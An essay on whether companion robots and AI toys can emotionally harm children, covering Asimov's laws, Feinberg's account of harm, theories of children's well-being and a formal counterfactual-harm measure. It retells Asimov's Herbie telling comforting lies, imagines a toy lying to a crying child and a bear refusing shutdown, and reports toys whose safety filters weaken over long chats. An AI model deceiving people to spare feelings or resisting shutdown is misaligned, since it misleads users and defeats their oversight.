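# Can a Robot Harm a Child Emotionally? How Machine Ethics Counts Distress, Loss and a Missing Toy

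## What does it mean for a robot to harm a child emotionally?

Robot ethics is the study of how people should design and use robots, and of how robots themselves should behave. Rule-based robot ethics, a long-standing part of the field, governs a robot's conduct by explicit rules or duties, and the first is usually a rule against harming people. That rule rests on nonmaleficence, the duty not to cause harm, as distinct from the duty to do good. The rule is fairly easy to apply to a factory robot arm, since everyone would agree that a crushed hand is harm. It is much harder to apply to a companion robot, which is a robot or robotic toy designed as a friend or playmate, because such a robot can frighten a child or leave her grieving without touching her. To judge whether it has broken the rule, one must first decide whether emotional harm counts, meaning harm to a person's feelings or mental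 health, or harm that works through them.

In a simple example, a five-year-old owns a talking bear with a camera, a microphone and an internet connection. She talks to it every day and treats it as a friend. Her parents have become worried about the bear and are thinking of taking it away. If they do, she will miss it. Would anyone have harmed her, and if so, who?

The bear is invented, but parents can buy a similar one. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes seven chatbot toys that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, tested for its yearly toy safety report. One was a $99 teddy bear. Two others, a rocket and a robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The pet also photographed a researcher unexpectedly, even in a mode that its maker says prevents new photos. In the same month,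 more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of such toys and refund families who already had one. A family that accepts the refund may well have to take the toy away from a small child who talks to it.

There are three ways the girl could come to miss a toy, and the robot has a different part in each:

- (a) A robot takes away an ordinary toy. A household robot tidying her room puts her cloth rabbit in the bin.
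- (b) A robot does nothing. The girl has lost the rabbit herself and is crying over it, and the bear, whose microphone picks up the crying, stays silent.
- (c) The robot is the toy. Her parents shut the bear in a cupboard, or the company behind it closes its servers and the bear stops talking.

Her feelings might be the same each time, but who acted is different. The household robot threw the rabbit out, the silent bear only failed to help, and when the bear itself goes, people have taken it or switched it off.

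Many families lost a robot friend at once when Embodied Inc. abruptly shut down the service behind Moxie, a foot-tall blue robot it had sold to teach children social skills. Videos of children sobbing and pleading for their friend spread on social media. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed four such clips to 72 American adults and asked who bore responsibility for the children's suffering. The adults named only people and institutions, most often the company, but also developers, marketers, parents and the government. The survey recorded adults' opinions after they watched four minutes of footage chosen because it showed distress, so it doesn't show how badly the children were affected or for how long.

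### Rules for robots and rules for their makers

A rule against harm can apply to the robot, which then has to check its possible actions against the rule, or to the people who design, sell and use the robot. Discussions of robot ethics shift easily between the two, and the conclusion about the girl's case depends on which one is meant.

The best-known rules for robots come from science fiction. *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) collects Asimov's early stories about robots whose manufacturer builds three laws into their brains. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, all three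 first appeared together in a story of March 1942, ten months after the First Law appeared alone.

Suppose these laws governed the girl's robots and her grief counted as harm. The household robot would break the First Law by throwing out the rabbit. The silent bear would break it too, because the law also forbids allowing harm through inaction. (Asimov later imagined robots built without that clause, and a bear of that sort could ignore her crying without breaking the law.) The First Law binds the bear but not the parents or the company, so it wouldn't stop them from taking the bear away. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article that treats the stories as a thought experiment in engineering design, notes that in several of them a robot need not obey an order to destroy itself if obeying would harm a human. By the same reasoning, since the girl would be heartbroken,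 the bear could refuse to let the parents switch it off.

Real robots do not run on Asimov's laws. Clarke says the laws were mainly a literary device, and that Asimov was pleased to find "just enough ambiguity" in them to keep supplying him with plots. Clarke also concluded that the stories, taken together, disprove Asimov's original idea that a set of rules could reliably constrain a robot. In the fiction, a robot's brain makes disobedience physically impossible. Chatbot toys have no such safeguard, and Daily Voice reports that two of the seven toys in the PIRG tests had safety filters that became less reliable the longer a conversation went on.

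*MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for testing how software agents handle ranked moral rules, includes a ranking in which the agent must first minimise the number of humans harmed, then the number of animals harmed, then harm to itself, and last the number of robots harmed. An agent can follow that ranking only if someone has settled what counts as harm to a human. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) includes a defence of machines that follow ethical principles. On this view, a robot should have no emotions, since principles are a better guide than emotional whims, but it must recognise the feelings of the people it deals with and respond to them properly. The silent bear would fail that standard whether or not the girl's crying counts as harm.

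Other rules are for the people who make robots. Clarke considered whether engineers could embed laws in robots, then turned to using the content of those laws as guidelines for people, from a system's first design through to its maintenance. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for human-shaped robots, includes a principle of nonmaleficence that covers psychological harm and the erosion of trust as well as physical injury. The law also belongs in this group. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), which concerns the burden of proof when an AI system does damage, includes hypothetical scenarios about a robot in a school. In one, the robot hits a child and breaks the child's glasses. In another, a child who plays with the robot regularly comes to prefer it to people and may become dependent on it or depressed.

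A toy's maker can address emotional harm in ways the toy cannot, such as by deciding years in advance what will happen to the product when the money runs out. One of the adults in the survey by Yang and colleagues wanted robots like Moxie to keep some basic functions after the company and its servers had gone. That is a duty nobody could sensibly program into the bear. A rule for makers also covers toys that could not follow a rule about emotional harm themselves, because they cannot tell when someone is upset.

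### Two stories about robots and feelings

Asimov's stories are useful here because he worked out, early and in detail, what happens when a rule against harm ignores feelings and what happens when it counts all of them. The stories are not evidence about children or machines.

Asimov published "Robbie" in 1940 and revised it for *I, Robot*. In the revised version, eight-year-old Gloria Weston has had Robbie, a mute robot nursemaid, for two years. Her mother wants to get rid of him because she is afraid that some part will work loose and he will go berserk, and because she dislikes that Gloria won't play with other children. Gloria's father answers the first worry by citing the First Law, which he says makes it mathematically impossible for a robot to harm a human being. About the second, he says only that he has seen hundreds of children who would rather have their dog than their father.

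The mother gets her way, and Robbie is gone when Gloria comes home from a show. Her parents give her a collie and tell her that Robbie walked away. She screams that he was a person and her friend. "Childish griefs are never lasting," says her mother, who expects it to pass in a few days. But even after Gloria stops crying, she doesn't smile. She can't bear the sight of the dog, so it has to go back, and she loses five pounds in a month. A trip to New York cheers her up at once, but only because she believes the family is going there to hire detectives to find Robbie. Her father then arranges a tour of a factory where Robbie is working. Gloria runs towards Robbie into the path of a tractor, he snatches her clear, and her mother relents.

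Throughout the argument over Robbie, the First Law is supposed to rule out only bodily harm, so it doesn't cover Gloria's misery. Her mother calls the misery silly and mentions Gloria's health only after it has made Gloria lose weight. Her parents caused the misery, not Robbie. They also lied to her about it, and the lie might have wronged her even if she had soon forgotten Robbie.

Robbie himself hurts Gloria only during the rescue, when he knocks the breath out of her. Clarke reads this as a judgment that a moment of breathlessness is less harmful than being hit by a tractor. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* gives almost the same example, a robot that rightly pushes a child over to stop the child running in front of a car. So a robot that handles physical harm sensibly has to compare degrees of harm and accept a small harm to prevent a large one. No character in "Robbie"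 considers how a month of grief would compare with these physical harms.

In *Hi, Robot*, the psychologist Wellman compares Gloria with 240 children aged 3 to 18 whom he and Kimberly Brink interviewed about three robots shown to them on video. Children under nine did not find even a very human-like robot especially creepy, and the younger ones liked a robot better when they believed it could think and make decisions. These findings fit Gloria's affection for Robbie and suggest that a five-year-old could easily take to a talking bear. They don't show how long such a child would grieve, because the researchers did not take anything away from the children.

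"Liar!", from 1941, goes to the other extreme. An unexplained assembly fault has left a robot, Herbie, able to read minds. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, is secretly in love with a colleague, and Herbie tells her that the colleague loves her back. He tells an ambitious mathematician that the director has resigned and named him as successor. Both statements are false. Calvin finds out when the colleague mentions he is about to marry someone else, and Herbie, trying to spare her, insists she is only dreaming.

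Calvin then works out what has gone wrong. The First Law forbids harm, and when she asks the two men what kind, one of them answers, "any kind." "But what about hurt feelings?" she replies. Herbie knows what each person longs to hear and that any other answer will hurt, so he has been obeying the law as he understands it. The director and the mathematician want to know what went wrong in Herbie's assembly. Herbie knows, but getting the solution from a machine would wound their pride, and withholding it would also hurt them. To destroy him, Calvin recites both halves of this dilemma over and over until he screams and collapses.

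Two assumptions lead to this disaster. Herbie counts every hurt as an injury, however slight or brief, so he thinks the law forbids bruising an ego just as it forbids breaking an arm. He also attends to the immediate hurt and neglects the later one he is causing. Calvin's few days of happiness make the truth far worse when she learns it. The website Asimov Reviews raises the general problem of how a robot should balance a person's long-term needs against their short-term ones. A companion robot could make Herbie's mistake without reading minds. If the girl asks whether her rabbit is coming back, the robot could say yes because that would stop her crying tonight.

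### What Clarke says about the word "harm"

Clarke considers the definition of injury and harm a particularly troublesome ambiguity in the laws. Death, mortal danger and injuries that do not threaten life are already hard to tell apart, he says, and psychological harm adds to the difficulty. He argues that any robot aware of human feelings, whether its makers supplied that awareness or it developed later, would have to assess psychological as well as physical harm. His example comes from one of Asimov's later novels, in which a robot reasons that rebuffing a friendly gesture would be an injury.

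The claim applies only if the robot knows about the distress. Herbie knows because he reads minds, while the girl's bear has a microphone. Asimov Reviews asks whether an ordinary robot would have behaved as Herbie did if Calvin had said aloud, in its presence, that she lived with the pain of unrequited love. A similar question applies to a toy that records a child sobbing. Daily Voice notes that some chatbot toys sold online are advertised as able to track a child's emotional growth. A seller who makes that promise would struggle to argue that the toy could not have known the child was unhappy. But the First Law would require the toy to judge whether the sobbing matters, and picking up the sound with a microphone falls far short of that.

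Clarke also argues that robots under the First Law might be of limited use in looking after children, because discipline upsets them. In one of the stories he cites, it takes a robot generations to learn that what looks like cruelty may be kindness in the long run. Clarke shows convincingly that a robot that understood feelings could not consider only physical injury, but he offers no test for deciding which feelings count or how much.

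If the five-year-old cries for an evening after losing her bear, has anyone harmed her, or is she only upset? If she has been harmed, should we compare her with how she was last week, when she had the bear, or with how she would be if nobody had ever given her one? A rule never to cause harm may become impossible to obey once feelings count, because taking the bear away and letting her keep it could each hurt her. A less strict rule would still have to distinguish a bad night from lasting damage, and it is unclear whether anyone can measure the difference. Another question, raised by Gloria's mother, is whether a robot friend can spoil a child's relationships with people, perhaps without the child feeling any loss. We also need to know which emotional harms the manufacturer would be responsible for under existing standards and laws. Because the bear watches and records the girl, her parents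 must weigh any harm in taking it away against the harm of letting it stay.

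## Is a child who misses a toy harmed, or only upset?

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg drew the best-known distinction between hurting people and harming them. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he asked what conduct the criminal law may forbid because it harms somebody, so he couldn't count every unpleasant feeling as harm. *Harm* (Cohen, 2018), which defends a revised version of Feinberg's account, quotes his definition of harm as "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest." A person has an interest in something when she stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. By this definition, she can feel dreadful without being harmed, if none of her interests has been set back.

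In an earlier essay, *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg distinguished two kinds of interest. Welfare interests are interests in things a person needs whatever her goals are, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests rest on her long-range goals, such as writing a book, raising a family or building a dream house. Wanting something badly isn't enough to give her an interest in it. A football fan who hasn't bet on the match may long for a win but has no stake in it, and a passing wish to go to the cinema doesn't create a stake either. The want has to be stable and deep-rooted, and its object has to be something she can reasonably hope for and influence.

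Feinberg calls disappointment a "loss" only in inverted commas. Someone may be disappointed because she has lost something she had a stake in. But if the disappointment is her only loss, he thinks she has not been harmed.

Suppose the household robot throws away two of the girl's toys in the same month. One is a plastic dinosaur from a party bag. She howls for twenty minutes and has forgotten it by the weekend. The other is the cloth rabbit she has slept with since she was a baby. Without it she sleeps badly and is too tired to play the next day. She could howl just as loudly over either toy, but sleep is part of health, and Feinberg holds that people have a stake in their health even if they don't want it. So losing the rabbit, unlike losing the dinosaur, sets back a welfare interest. Gloria Weston's grief in "Robbie" would count as harm for the same reason, at least once she began to lose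 weight.

The girl seems to have an ulterior interest in keeping the rabbit, though this is less clear, since five-year-olds don't have many long-range goals and Feinberg plainly had adults in mind. Her want seems enough to give her a stake because it has lasted most of her life, which makes it about as stable as any want of hers can be, and because she can act on it, for example by checking that the rabbit is in the bag before she leaves her grandmother's house.

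Feinberg's book also gives "harm" a narrower sense. In criminal law, Cohen explains, a setback counts as harm only if it also wrongs the person. If a branch of your own tree falls on your head, nobody has wronged you, so you have no claim against anyone. (Cohen calls any such setback a "hurt", even if the person never feels it, though most people use the word for a feeling.) In this narrower sense, parents who take away an unsafe bear for good reasons don't harm their daughter, however long she grieves. That may be the right result for a court, but a robot's rule needs the broader sense, in which any setback to a person's interests is a harm, because otherwise the robot would have to know what is wrong before it could apply the rule.

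Another restriction in the earlier essay fits robots badly. Feinberg says that only human beings, acting alone or in organisations, can invade an interest, and that an earthquake causes harm only in the everyday sense of the word. Taken literally, this restriction treats a household robot like an earthquake, so a lawyer asking who had harmed the girl would have to look to the people who built the robot or left it to tidy her room.

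Hurts can matter even if they aren't harms. According to the encyclopedia entry *Joel Feinberg*, Feinberg asked whether some experiences are harmless in themselves yet so unpleasant that people may demand legal protection from them. A toy designer could likewise try to spare children pointless misery without first proving that it harms them.

### Pleasure, desire and objective goods

Whether losing a toy makes a child worse off depends partly on what is good for children. Skelton's *Children and Well-Being* examines how well the main philosophical theories of well-being apply to children. These theories lead to different conclusions about the two toys.

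Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad, so a hedonist doesn't distinguish being hurt from being harmed. The girl's distress over the dinosaur is bad for her for about twenty minutes, and the pleasure of a biscuit might make up for it. Losing the rabbit is worse because it brings more bad hours, both awake at night and irritable during the day. The lost sleep matters only if it makes her feel worse. Skelton credits hedonism with explaining why play, friendship and sport matter to children, and with applying to babies and animals as well as adults. Hedonism also implies that her parents do her no harm if they tell her the rabbit has gone on holiday, and she cheers up and never learns the truth.

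On the desire theory, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. The girl wanted the dinosaur, so binning it was bad for her, but it is hard to see why that should matter once she has stopped caring. Gheaus (2021), in *Childhood*, a survey of philosophical work on the subject, mentions the further doubt that fulfilling a child's desire may have no value in itself when adults are right to frustrate it. The frustration is still usually bad for the child because it is unpleasant, which makes the harm mostly a matter of how she feels.

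According to the desire theory, losing the rabbit harms the girl because it frustrates a strong desire she has every night. But few five-year-olds want to go to sleep, so on this theory losing sleep harms her only if tiredness stops her getting other things she wants. Skelton rejects the desire theory for children on similar grounds, arguing that their desires have too little depth and breadth to cover everything that matters to how their lives go.

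An objective list consists of things that are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Skelton compares three such lists written for children. Samantha Brennan's includes unstructured imaginative play, relationships with children and adults, time outdoors, physical affection, and emotional and physical well-being. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift list five interests, including an emotional interest in managing one's feelings and connecting with other people. David Wendler's list explicitly includes sufficient sleep, so on his view losing the rabbit is clearly a setback. Wendler also counts a child's preferences and hopes, so the dinosaur matters a little. On the other two lists, the dinosaur hardly matters as long as the child has something else to play with.

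The usual objection to these lists is that they can count something as good for a child even if she gets nothing out of it. Skelton has therefore defended a hybrid, on which a child does well when she is happy in intellectual activity, valuable relationships and play. On this view, if the robot took the dinosaur in the middle of an absorbing game, the girl lost the rest of the game, which was a real though tiny loss. The hybrid explains the value of sleep less well, since it counts sleep as important only because a tired child plays and learns less happily. Skelton still concedes that objective lists may be the most promising theories for children. He also suspects that the dispute matters little in practice, because the rival theories lead to largely the same recommendations.

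He is right about the rabbit, since its loss is bad for her on all the theories. They differ much more on the talking bear. Skelton describes a familiar objection to hedonism, in which a person is happy because she falsely believes her friends and family love her. Many philosophers think her life would go better if the belief were true. Suppose they are right. The girl believes the bear is her friend, and if the bear feels nothing for her, she is in much the same position. Losing it deprives her of pleasure, comfort and a good deal of play, but not of a friendship. A hedonist would treat the loss the same as losing a real friend whose company was equally pleasant.

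### What is different about children

Philosophers have often assumed that a child's losses count for less than an adult's. Aristotle thought that a boy couldn't be happy, because happiness consists in excellent activity that he isn't yet capable of. Michael Slote, whom Gheaus quotes, held that success and failure in childhood matter mainly through their effects on the adult. On Slote's view, the loss of the rabbit matters mainly if it leaves the girl worse off as an adult, which it almost certainly won't.

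Skelton replies to Aristotle that children may do well in their own way. He adds that when a child is ill, people think her life is going badly now, even if they expect her to recover completely. The same is true when a child sleeps badly for a week. In *Children's Prudential Value*, Skelton describes three positions as puzzling, including the claim that childhood goods count for less in a life as a whole.

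Gheaus (2015), in *The 'Intrinsic Goods of Childhood' and the Just Society*, argues that childhood is good in itself. She borrows a thought experiment from Brennan about whether it would be rational to take a pill that turned newborns into adults at once. People who would refuse the pill think that childhood is more than preparation for adulthood. If it were only preparation, Gheaus argues, a successful adulthood could easily make up for a miserable childhood, as long as whatever caused the misery also caused the success. Gheaus (2015), in *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, adds that children can have good lives whether well-being consists of pleasure, satisfying simple desires or having certain objective goods.

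Some philosophers go further and hold that childhood has special goods, which adults can't enjoy or can't get as much out of. Colin Macleod has argued this about fantasy play and innocence. He also observes, in *Primary goods, capabilities, and children* (2012), that a major debate about what a just society should distribute had paid little explicit attention to children. Gheaus disagrees that play is special in this way, because she thinks it is good for adults too. But children also need play to develop, so more of it later can't make up for a childhood without it.

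These arguments show that depriving a child of play would harm her, but they show little about the loss of one toy, since a girl who loses a dinosaur still has the rest of the toy box. The rabbit gives her security, which the other toys don't. *On Being Attached* (Wonderly, 2016) describes an invented two-year-old, Blake, who takes a fluffy red blanket almost everywhere and furiously rejects a virtually identical one. On his first day of preschool he stands in a corner and won't go near the other children until his mother fetches the blanket from the car. On Wonderly's analysis, an attached person feels that she needs one particular thing and that nothing else will do, and her sense of well-being and general competence suffers without it.

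The rabbit fits that description, but the dinosaur doesn't. The part about competence matters most for the question of harm. Without his blanket, Blake is unhappy, but he also can't join in. Losing an object like this may therefore set back a child's interest in play and in other children's company, apart from how bad she feels. Wonderly builds on decades of psychological research into infants and their caregivers, and she notes that psychologists rarely extend the idea of attachment to objects. Researchers have to measure how strongly children bond with toys and robots.

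Wonderly also distinguishes feeling a need from having one. A person can be attached to an abusive spouse, feel worse without them, and still be better off apart. The girl might similarly be attached to a bear that is bad for her. Her attachment would then be a poor reason to let the bear stay, though taking it away would still have a downside.

A child also has fewer ways to repair a loss. Lotz (2017) traces children's particular vulnerability to their dependence on the people who care for them and to their not yet having the abilities that would reduce it. An adult who can't sleep without a certain pillow can buy another, but the girl can only ask her parents, who may decide the rabbit was getting too dirty anyway.

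### Can a loss be good for her?

Many parents would say that losing a toy now and then does a child good. She will lose far more important things later, and losing a toy rabbit is a fairly safe way to practise. This is an old argument. In a passage that Wonderly quotes, the Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised people to think of those they love as they would think of a jar or a crystal goblet, so that they will not be upset when it breaks. The philosopher Stanley Benn, whom Feinberg quotes, thought it might be in a child's interests to deny him some of the things he wants, so that he doesn't grow up habitually wanting the wrong ones. Some pains also do people good. Cohen gives the example of the ache from a strenuous workout, which adds to a person's well-being, and crying over a lost toy dinosaur may do the same.

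It is quite plausible that losing the dinosaur will toughen the girl up, but a later benefit doesn't show that there was no harm. An event can be bad for someone in one respect and good for her on balance. If the girl sleeps badly for a fortnight and comes out of it more resilient, the lost sleep was still bad for her. Skelton makes the same point in reverse, noting that the pleasure of a bout of heavy drinking may have been good for the drinker despite the hangover. Brennan complains that people who discuss corporal punishment often ask only whether it works and ignore how it affects a child's well-being during childhood. The same objection applies to saying that losing a toy will toughen a child up.

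Even if a loss would benefit a child, parents may not be entitled to impose it. Gheaus describes an argument that relies on the strict principle that nobody may impose a significant harm on someone without their consent unless it is necessary to prevent a greater harm. Losing the dinosaur is too trivial for the principle to apply. Losing the rabbit may be significant, and if it is, parents could justify throwing the rabbit out because it's full of mould, but not because the child needs to learn.

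The reply to the parents shows only that a loss can both harm and benefit a child. It doesn't show that every small loss is harmful, and losing the dinosaur probably wasn't. The parents are relying on the claim that children learn to cope from losses of this kind, which is a factual matter that philosophy can't settle. A child who recovers by the weekend may have learned that sadness passes, but it is much less clear what a child learns from lying awake for a month.

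### Relational harm

Suppose the parents shut the bear in a cupboard and tell the girl that it walked away, as Gloria's parents told her about Robbie. She is sad about the bear, but she believes her parents, so she doesn't feel that anything is wrong between her and them. There may still be relational harm, which is damage to a person's relationships, such as a child's trust in a parent, whether or not the person feels it.

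A sceptic would say that this is only distress under another name, and there is some evidence that the two are closely linked. In *The causes, phenomenology, and consequences of hurt feelings*, Leary, Springer and colleagues (1998) asked 164 people to describe a time when someone had hurt their feelings or when they had hurt someone else's. The hurt typically came from a sign that the other person didn't value the relationship, and the victims' distress correlated strongly with feeling rejected. But every account involved hurt feelings, so the study couldn't have detected damage that nobody felt.

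Distress and harm can each occur without the other. If her mother puts the rabbit in the washing machine, the girl may be furious for an hour, but she will trust her mother as much as ever. With the lie about the cupboard, she is calm about her parents, but her trust in them is misplaced. If she finds the bear one day and feels betrayed, she will be upset because her parents lied to her, which they did long before she found out. This is a reply to the sceptic's claim that the lie harms her only if she discovers it and feels betrayed. Feinberg makes a similar point about pleasure when he argues that people feel satisfied because they believe they have got what they wanted, so the feeling can't be all that they wanted.

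Damage to a relationship can also show up as caution. Gheaus notes that young children readily trust people and confide in them, which makes an unusual kind of closeness possible. She wonders whether adults find this harder because they are mature or because other people have let them down. A girl who gradually stops telling her mother things might not be unhappy about it. She would still have less closeness, which is on nearly every list of what is good for children, and only a hedonist can treat that loss as nothing more than distress.

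Deceiving a child doesn't always damage her relationships, however. Skelton's own description of a child whose life is going well includes two friends working out how the Easter Bunny delivers his eggs, and hardly anyone would say that their parents have harmed them. The lie about the bear is more serious because the girl has lost something and has nobody but her parents to ask about it.

### Harm that the child never notices

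Lead paint on a toy can harm a child who feels well, so physical harm can go unnoticed. People disagree about whether something can also harm her if it never affects her body or her feelings.

Feinberg thought people can be harmed without knowing it. He says that a libel spread about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country damages his interest in a good reputation, even if he never hears of it. He also imagines a man who spends thirty years building an institution. It collapses a month before he dies, but his friends hide the news and he dies contented. Feinberg thinks it uncontroversial that the man has suffered grievous harm. He explains this with a distinction from W. D. Ross: a want is fulfilled when the wanted thing happens, and satisfied when the person has the pleasant feeling of believing it has happened. Feinberg thinks harm depends on fulfilment, so the man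 was harmed even though he died satisfied.

The opposing view is that nothing can make a person better or worse off unless it affects her experience. Skelton sets out two ways of defending it against cases like these. People may value real friendship and achievement only because chasing happiness directly doesn't work. Or evolution may have led them to believe that these things matter because the belief helped them reproduce, whether or not it was true. Skelton points out that the intuitions in favour of hedonism may be open to the same kind of suspicion, and if so, neither side gains much from these arguments.

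Feinberg's cases are harder to apply to a child than they appear. Suppose the parents replace the lost rabbit with an identical one, rub some dirt into it, and the girl sleeps soundly. Her want is satisfied, because she is content, but not fulfilled, because she wanted her own rabbit. Yet it seems absurd to say that losing the original seriously harmed her. A better explanation is that her real stake was in sleep and security, which she still has.

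The man with the institution had also spent thirty years caring about it, while the girl has invested nothing comparable in her reputation, privacy or character. Feinberg accepts that, as a result, corrupting a young child whose character is still unformed does the child no direct harm as long as he can still pursue his own interests effectively, though it may greatly harm his parents. So if the bear taught the girl to be spiteful and she still got on well enough in life, it might have harmed her parents but would not have directly harmed her. That is hard to believe, and it counts in favour of the objective lists, several of which include relationships or moral understanding regardless of what the child wants.

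Welfare interests can explain how a small child is harmed without noticing, because they don't depend on what she wants. They are interests in things she needs, such as her health and the reliability of the people who look after her. It is less clear whether a bear that secretly records her damages any of these interests, since that depends on what happens to the recordings.

### Four definitions of harm

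Four definitions cover most of the positions that people take on the missing toy.

- (1) Harm is physical injury only. *There Are No Band-Aids for Emotions* (2021), a study of how children aged five to ten judge emotional harm, notes that researchers have mostly treated harm as physical damage. By this definition neither toy's loss is harm, unless lack of sleep makes the girl ill. It is the easiest definition to apply, but it counts a grazed knee and ignores a month of grief.
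- (2) Harm is any felt distress. This is how Herbie understood the First Law. Losing the dinosaur is harm, and so is putting the rabbit in the wash. A lie that the girl never discovers isn't.
- (3) Harm is serious or lasting psychological impairment. Procedures Online's *Emotional Abuse*, a page of British child-protection guidance, has wording of this sort, "severe and persistent adverse effects on the child's emotional development." The dinosaur doesn't come close, and the rabbit would count only if the bad nights went on and began to affect her development.
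- (4) Harm is a setback to interests, including relational interests and setbacks that the child doesn't feel. Losing the rabbit is harm and losing the dinosaur isn't. The lie about the cupboard is harm if it damages a trust she depends on, even if she never finds out.

The choice between (2) and (3) is related to a question in *Health, justice and happiness during childhood* about whether a just society, if it owes its children mental health, also owes them happiness. Someone who accepts (3) can say no and regard ordinary sadness as part of a healthy childhood, while someone who accepts (2) has to treat all sadness as a harm, even when it is worth accepting.

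Definition (4) fits the arguments about the two toys best, because it explains why the rabbit matters more than the dinosaur even when the crying is the same. But it might count too much as harm. Shaw and Tanyi, who write about the limits of legal and social coercion, call this a "scope problem", because a definition of harm should exclude conduct that merely affects people badly but still include real harms. A friend who moves away, or a grandmother who stops visiting, might set back a child's interests more than losing any toy could. Applying definition (4) also requires saying where the child's interests stood before the loss, or where they would have stood without it.

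## Harmed compared with what?

Parents who take a talking bear from a five-year-old probably leave her worse off than she was the day before, though she may still be better off than if she had never had one. Anyone who says they harmed her is comparing her situation with another, called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can settle the answer before anyone considers how upset she is.

The usual starting point is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if she would have been better off had it not occurred (Johansson and Risberg, 2022, *A Simple Analysis of Harm*). This works well when the household robot throws out the girl's cloth rabbit by mistake. Without the mistake, the rabbit would be on her bed and she would be asleep. The size of the harm is the difference between how well her life goes and how well it would have gone.

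Another option is a historical baseline, which Zhou (2024) defends in *What it means for an event to harm*. On this view, an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off than before. The two baselines agree about the rabbit in the bin, but they give different answers when a child's life was about to improve. Suppose the rabbit has been missing for a week, her grandmother posts it back, and the robot throws the parcel away unopened. The girl is no worse off than she was that morning, though she would have been much happier by bedtime if she had received the parcel. The historical baseline therefore implies that the robot did her no harm, which is hard to believe. Zhou argues that the objections to this baseline aren't fatal, but the counterfactual account implies that the robot harmed her without any extra argument.

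### Taking away the bear

The counterfactual account works less well when the robot is the toy. If the parents hadn't put the bear in the cupboard on Monday, the girl might have kept it for years. But they were already worried, so perhaps they would have put it there on Friday, and because of Monday's decision she lost only four days with it. Or they might have lost patience and taken away everything with a battery in it, in which case taking only the bear left her better off. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a similar case from the philosophical literature, in which the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. If the baseline is spraying both eyes, he hasn't harmed Batman, which is absurd, since he could have left Batman alone.

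The answer also depends on which event we imagine had not happened. When the company behind Moxie shut down its servers, one parent might have blamed the shutdown, and so compared the child's situation with one where the robot still talks. Another might have blamed the company for selling a child a friend that would stop working if the company ran out of money. Without that sale, the child would have avoided the grief but also missed the fun of having the robot.

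A third possible baseline is what the child was entitled to expect, such as a few weeks' warning and a proper goodbye. The counterfactual account excludes this baseline unless the company would have given the warning. Yet the shutdown seems wrong in large part because it was abrupt.

Scoring the girl's whole year from 0 to 1, where higher is better for her, makes the differences easier to see. These scores are invented, and where real ones might come from is a separate problem.

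- She keeps the bear all year: 0.9.
- Halfway through the year, her parents wean her off it gradually, with plenty of warning: 0.7.
- Halfway through the year, they shut it in a cupboard one morning: 0.6.
- She never has a bear: 0.5.

The last score is the lowest because it leaves out six months of play. Someone who thinks a grieving child would have been better off without the bear can swap the last two scores and will then find harm against every baseline. The scores assume that the bear is safe, which her parents doubt.

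### Choosing a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula that a machine could use. They compare the act with a default action, which the person asking about harm has to name, rather than asking what would have happened without the act. The default might be a placebo for a new drug, or the standard treatment for a negligent doctor.

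They start from a structural causal model, which lists the relevant variables, gives an equation for how each depends on its causes, and assigns probabilities to hidden factors. The harm of an action, once its outcome is known, is then:

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum Σ runs over every possible value of y′. (Richens and colleagues write an integral, which also covers outcomes that vary continuously.) The symbols mean the following:

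- h is the amount of harm, and M is the causal model.
- a is the action someone took, here putting the bear in the cupboard, and ā is the default action.
- x is the context, meaning facts that the action can't affect, such as the girl's age.
- y is the actual outcome, Y(ā) is the outcome that the default action would have produced in the same case, and y′ is one value it might have had.
- P(… | a, x, y; M) is the probability of that alternative outcome according to the model, given what actually happened.
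- U is utility, or how good a situation is for the person affected.
- max{0, …} counts the amount by which she falls short of the default and ignores any amount by which she exceeds it.

If the default action is to leave the bear where it is, she would certainly have kept it in the model, so the harm is max{0, 0.9 − 0.6} = 0.3.

Nothing the parents do that morning can make it true that she never had a bear. To use that baseline, we have to compare a longer course of action, giving her the bear and later taking it away, with the default of never giving it to her. The harm is then max{0, 0.5 − 0.6}, which is 0. We could also make the cupboard the default, perhaps because parents are advised to remove such toys for safety. That also gives 0, but trivially, because it compares the action with itself. Richens and colleagues accept this result, saying that the default is only a point of comparison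 and needn't be the morally right thing to do.

The outcome y is unknown before anyone acts, so expected harm is an average over the possible outcomes. It is written E[h | a, x; M] and equals the sum over all outcomes of P(y | a, x; M) × h(a, x, y; M). Expected benefit is calculated the same way with the two utilities reversed. The expected utility of an action minus that of the default always equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm.

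A machine that maximises expected utility will therefore cause any amount of extra harm if the extra benefit is slightly larger. To prevent this, Richens and colleagues have it maximise the average of V = U − λh instead, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the machine's harm aversion. When λ is 0, harm has no weight beyond its effect on utility. With a higher λ, the machine causes extra harm only if each unit of it brings at least 1 + λ units of benefit.

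Suppose a household robot could swap the bear for a safer toy. There is an 80% chance that the girl loves the new toy and her year scores 1.0, and a 20% chance that she grieves and it scores 0.6. If the robot leaves the bear, her year scores 0.9 for certain. Swapping has an expected benefit of 0.08 and an expected harm of 0.06, so its expected utility is 0.92, and a robot that gives harm no extra weight (λ = 0) makes the swap. At λ = 1, subtracting the expected harm lowers the swap's value to 0.86, so the robot leaves the bear alone, as it does for any λ above 1/3.

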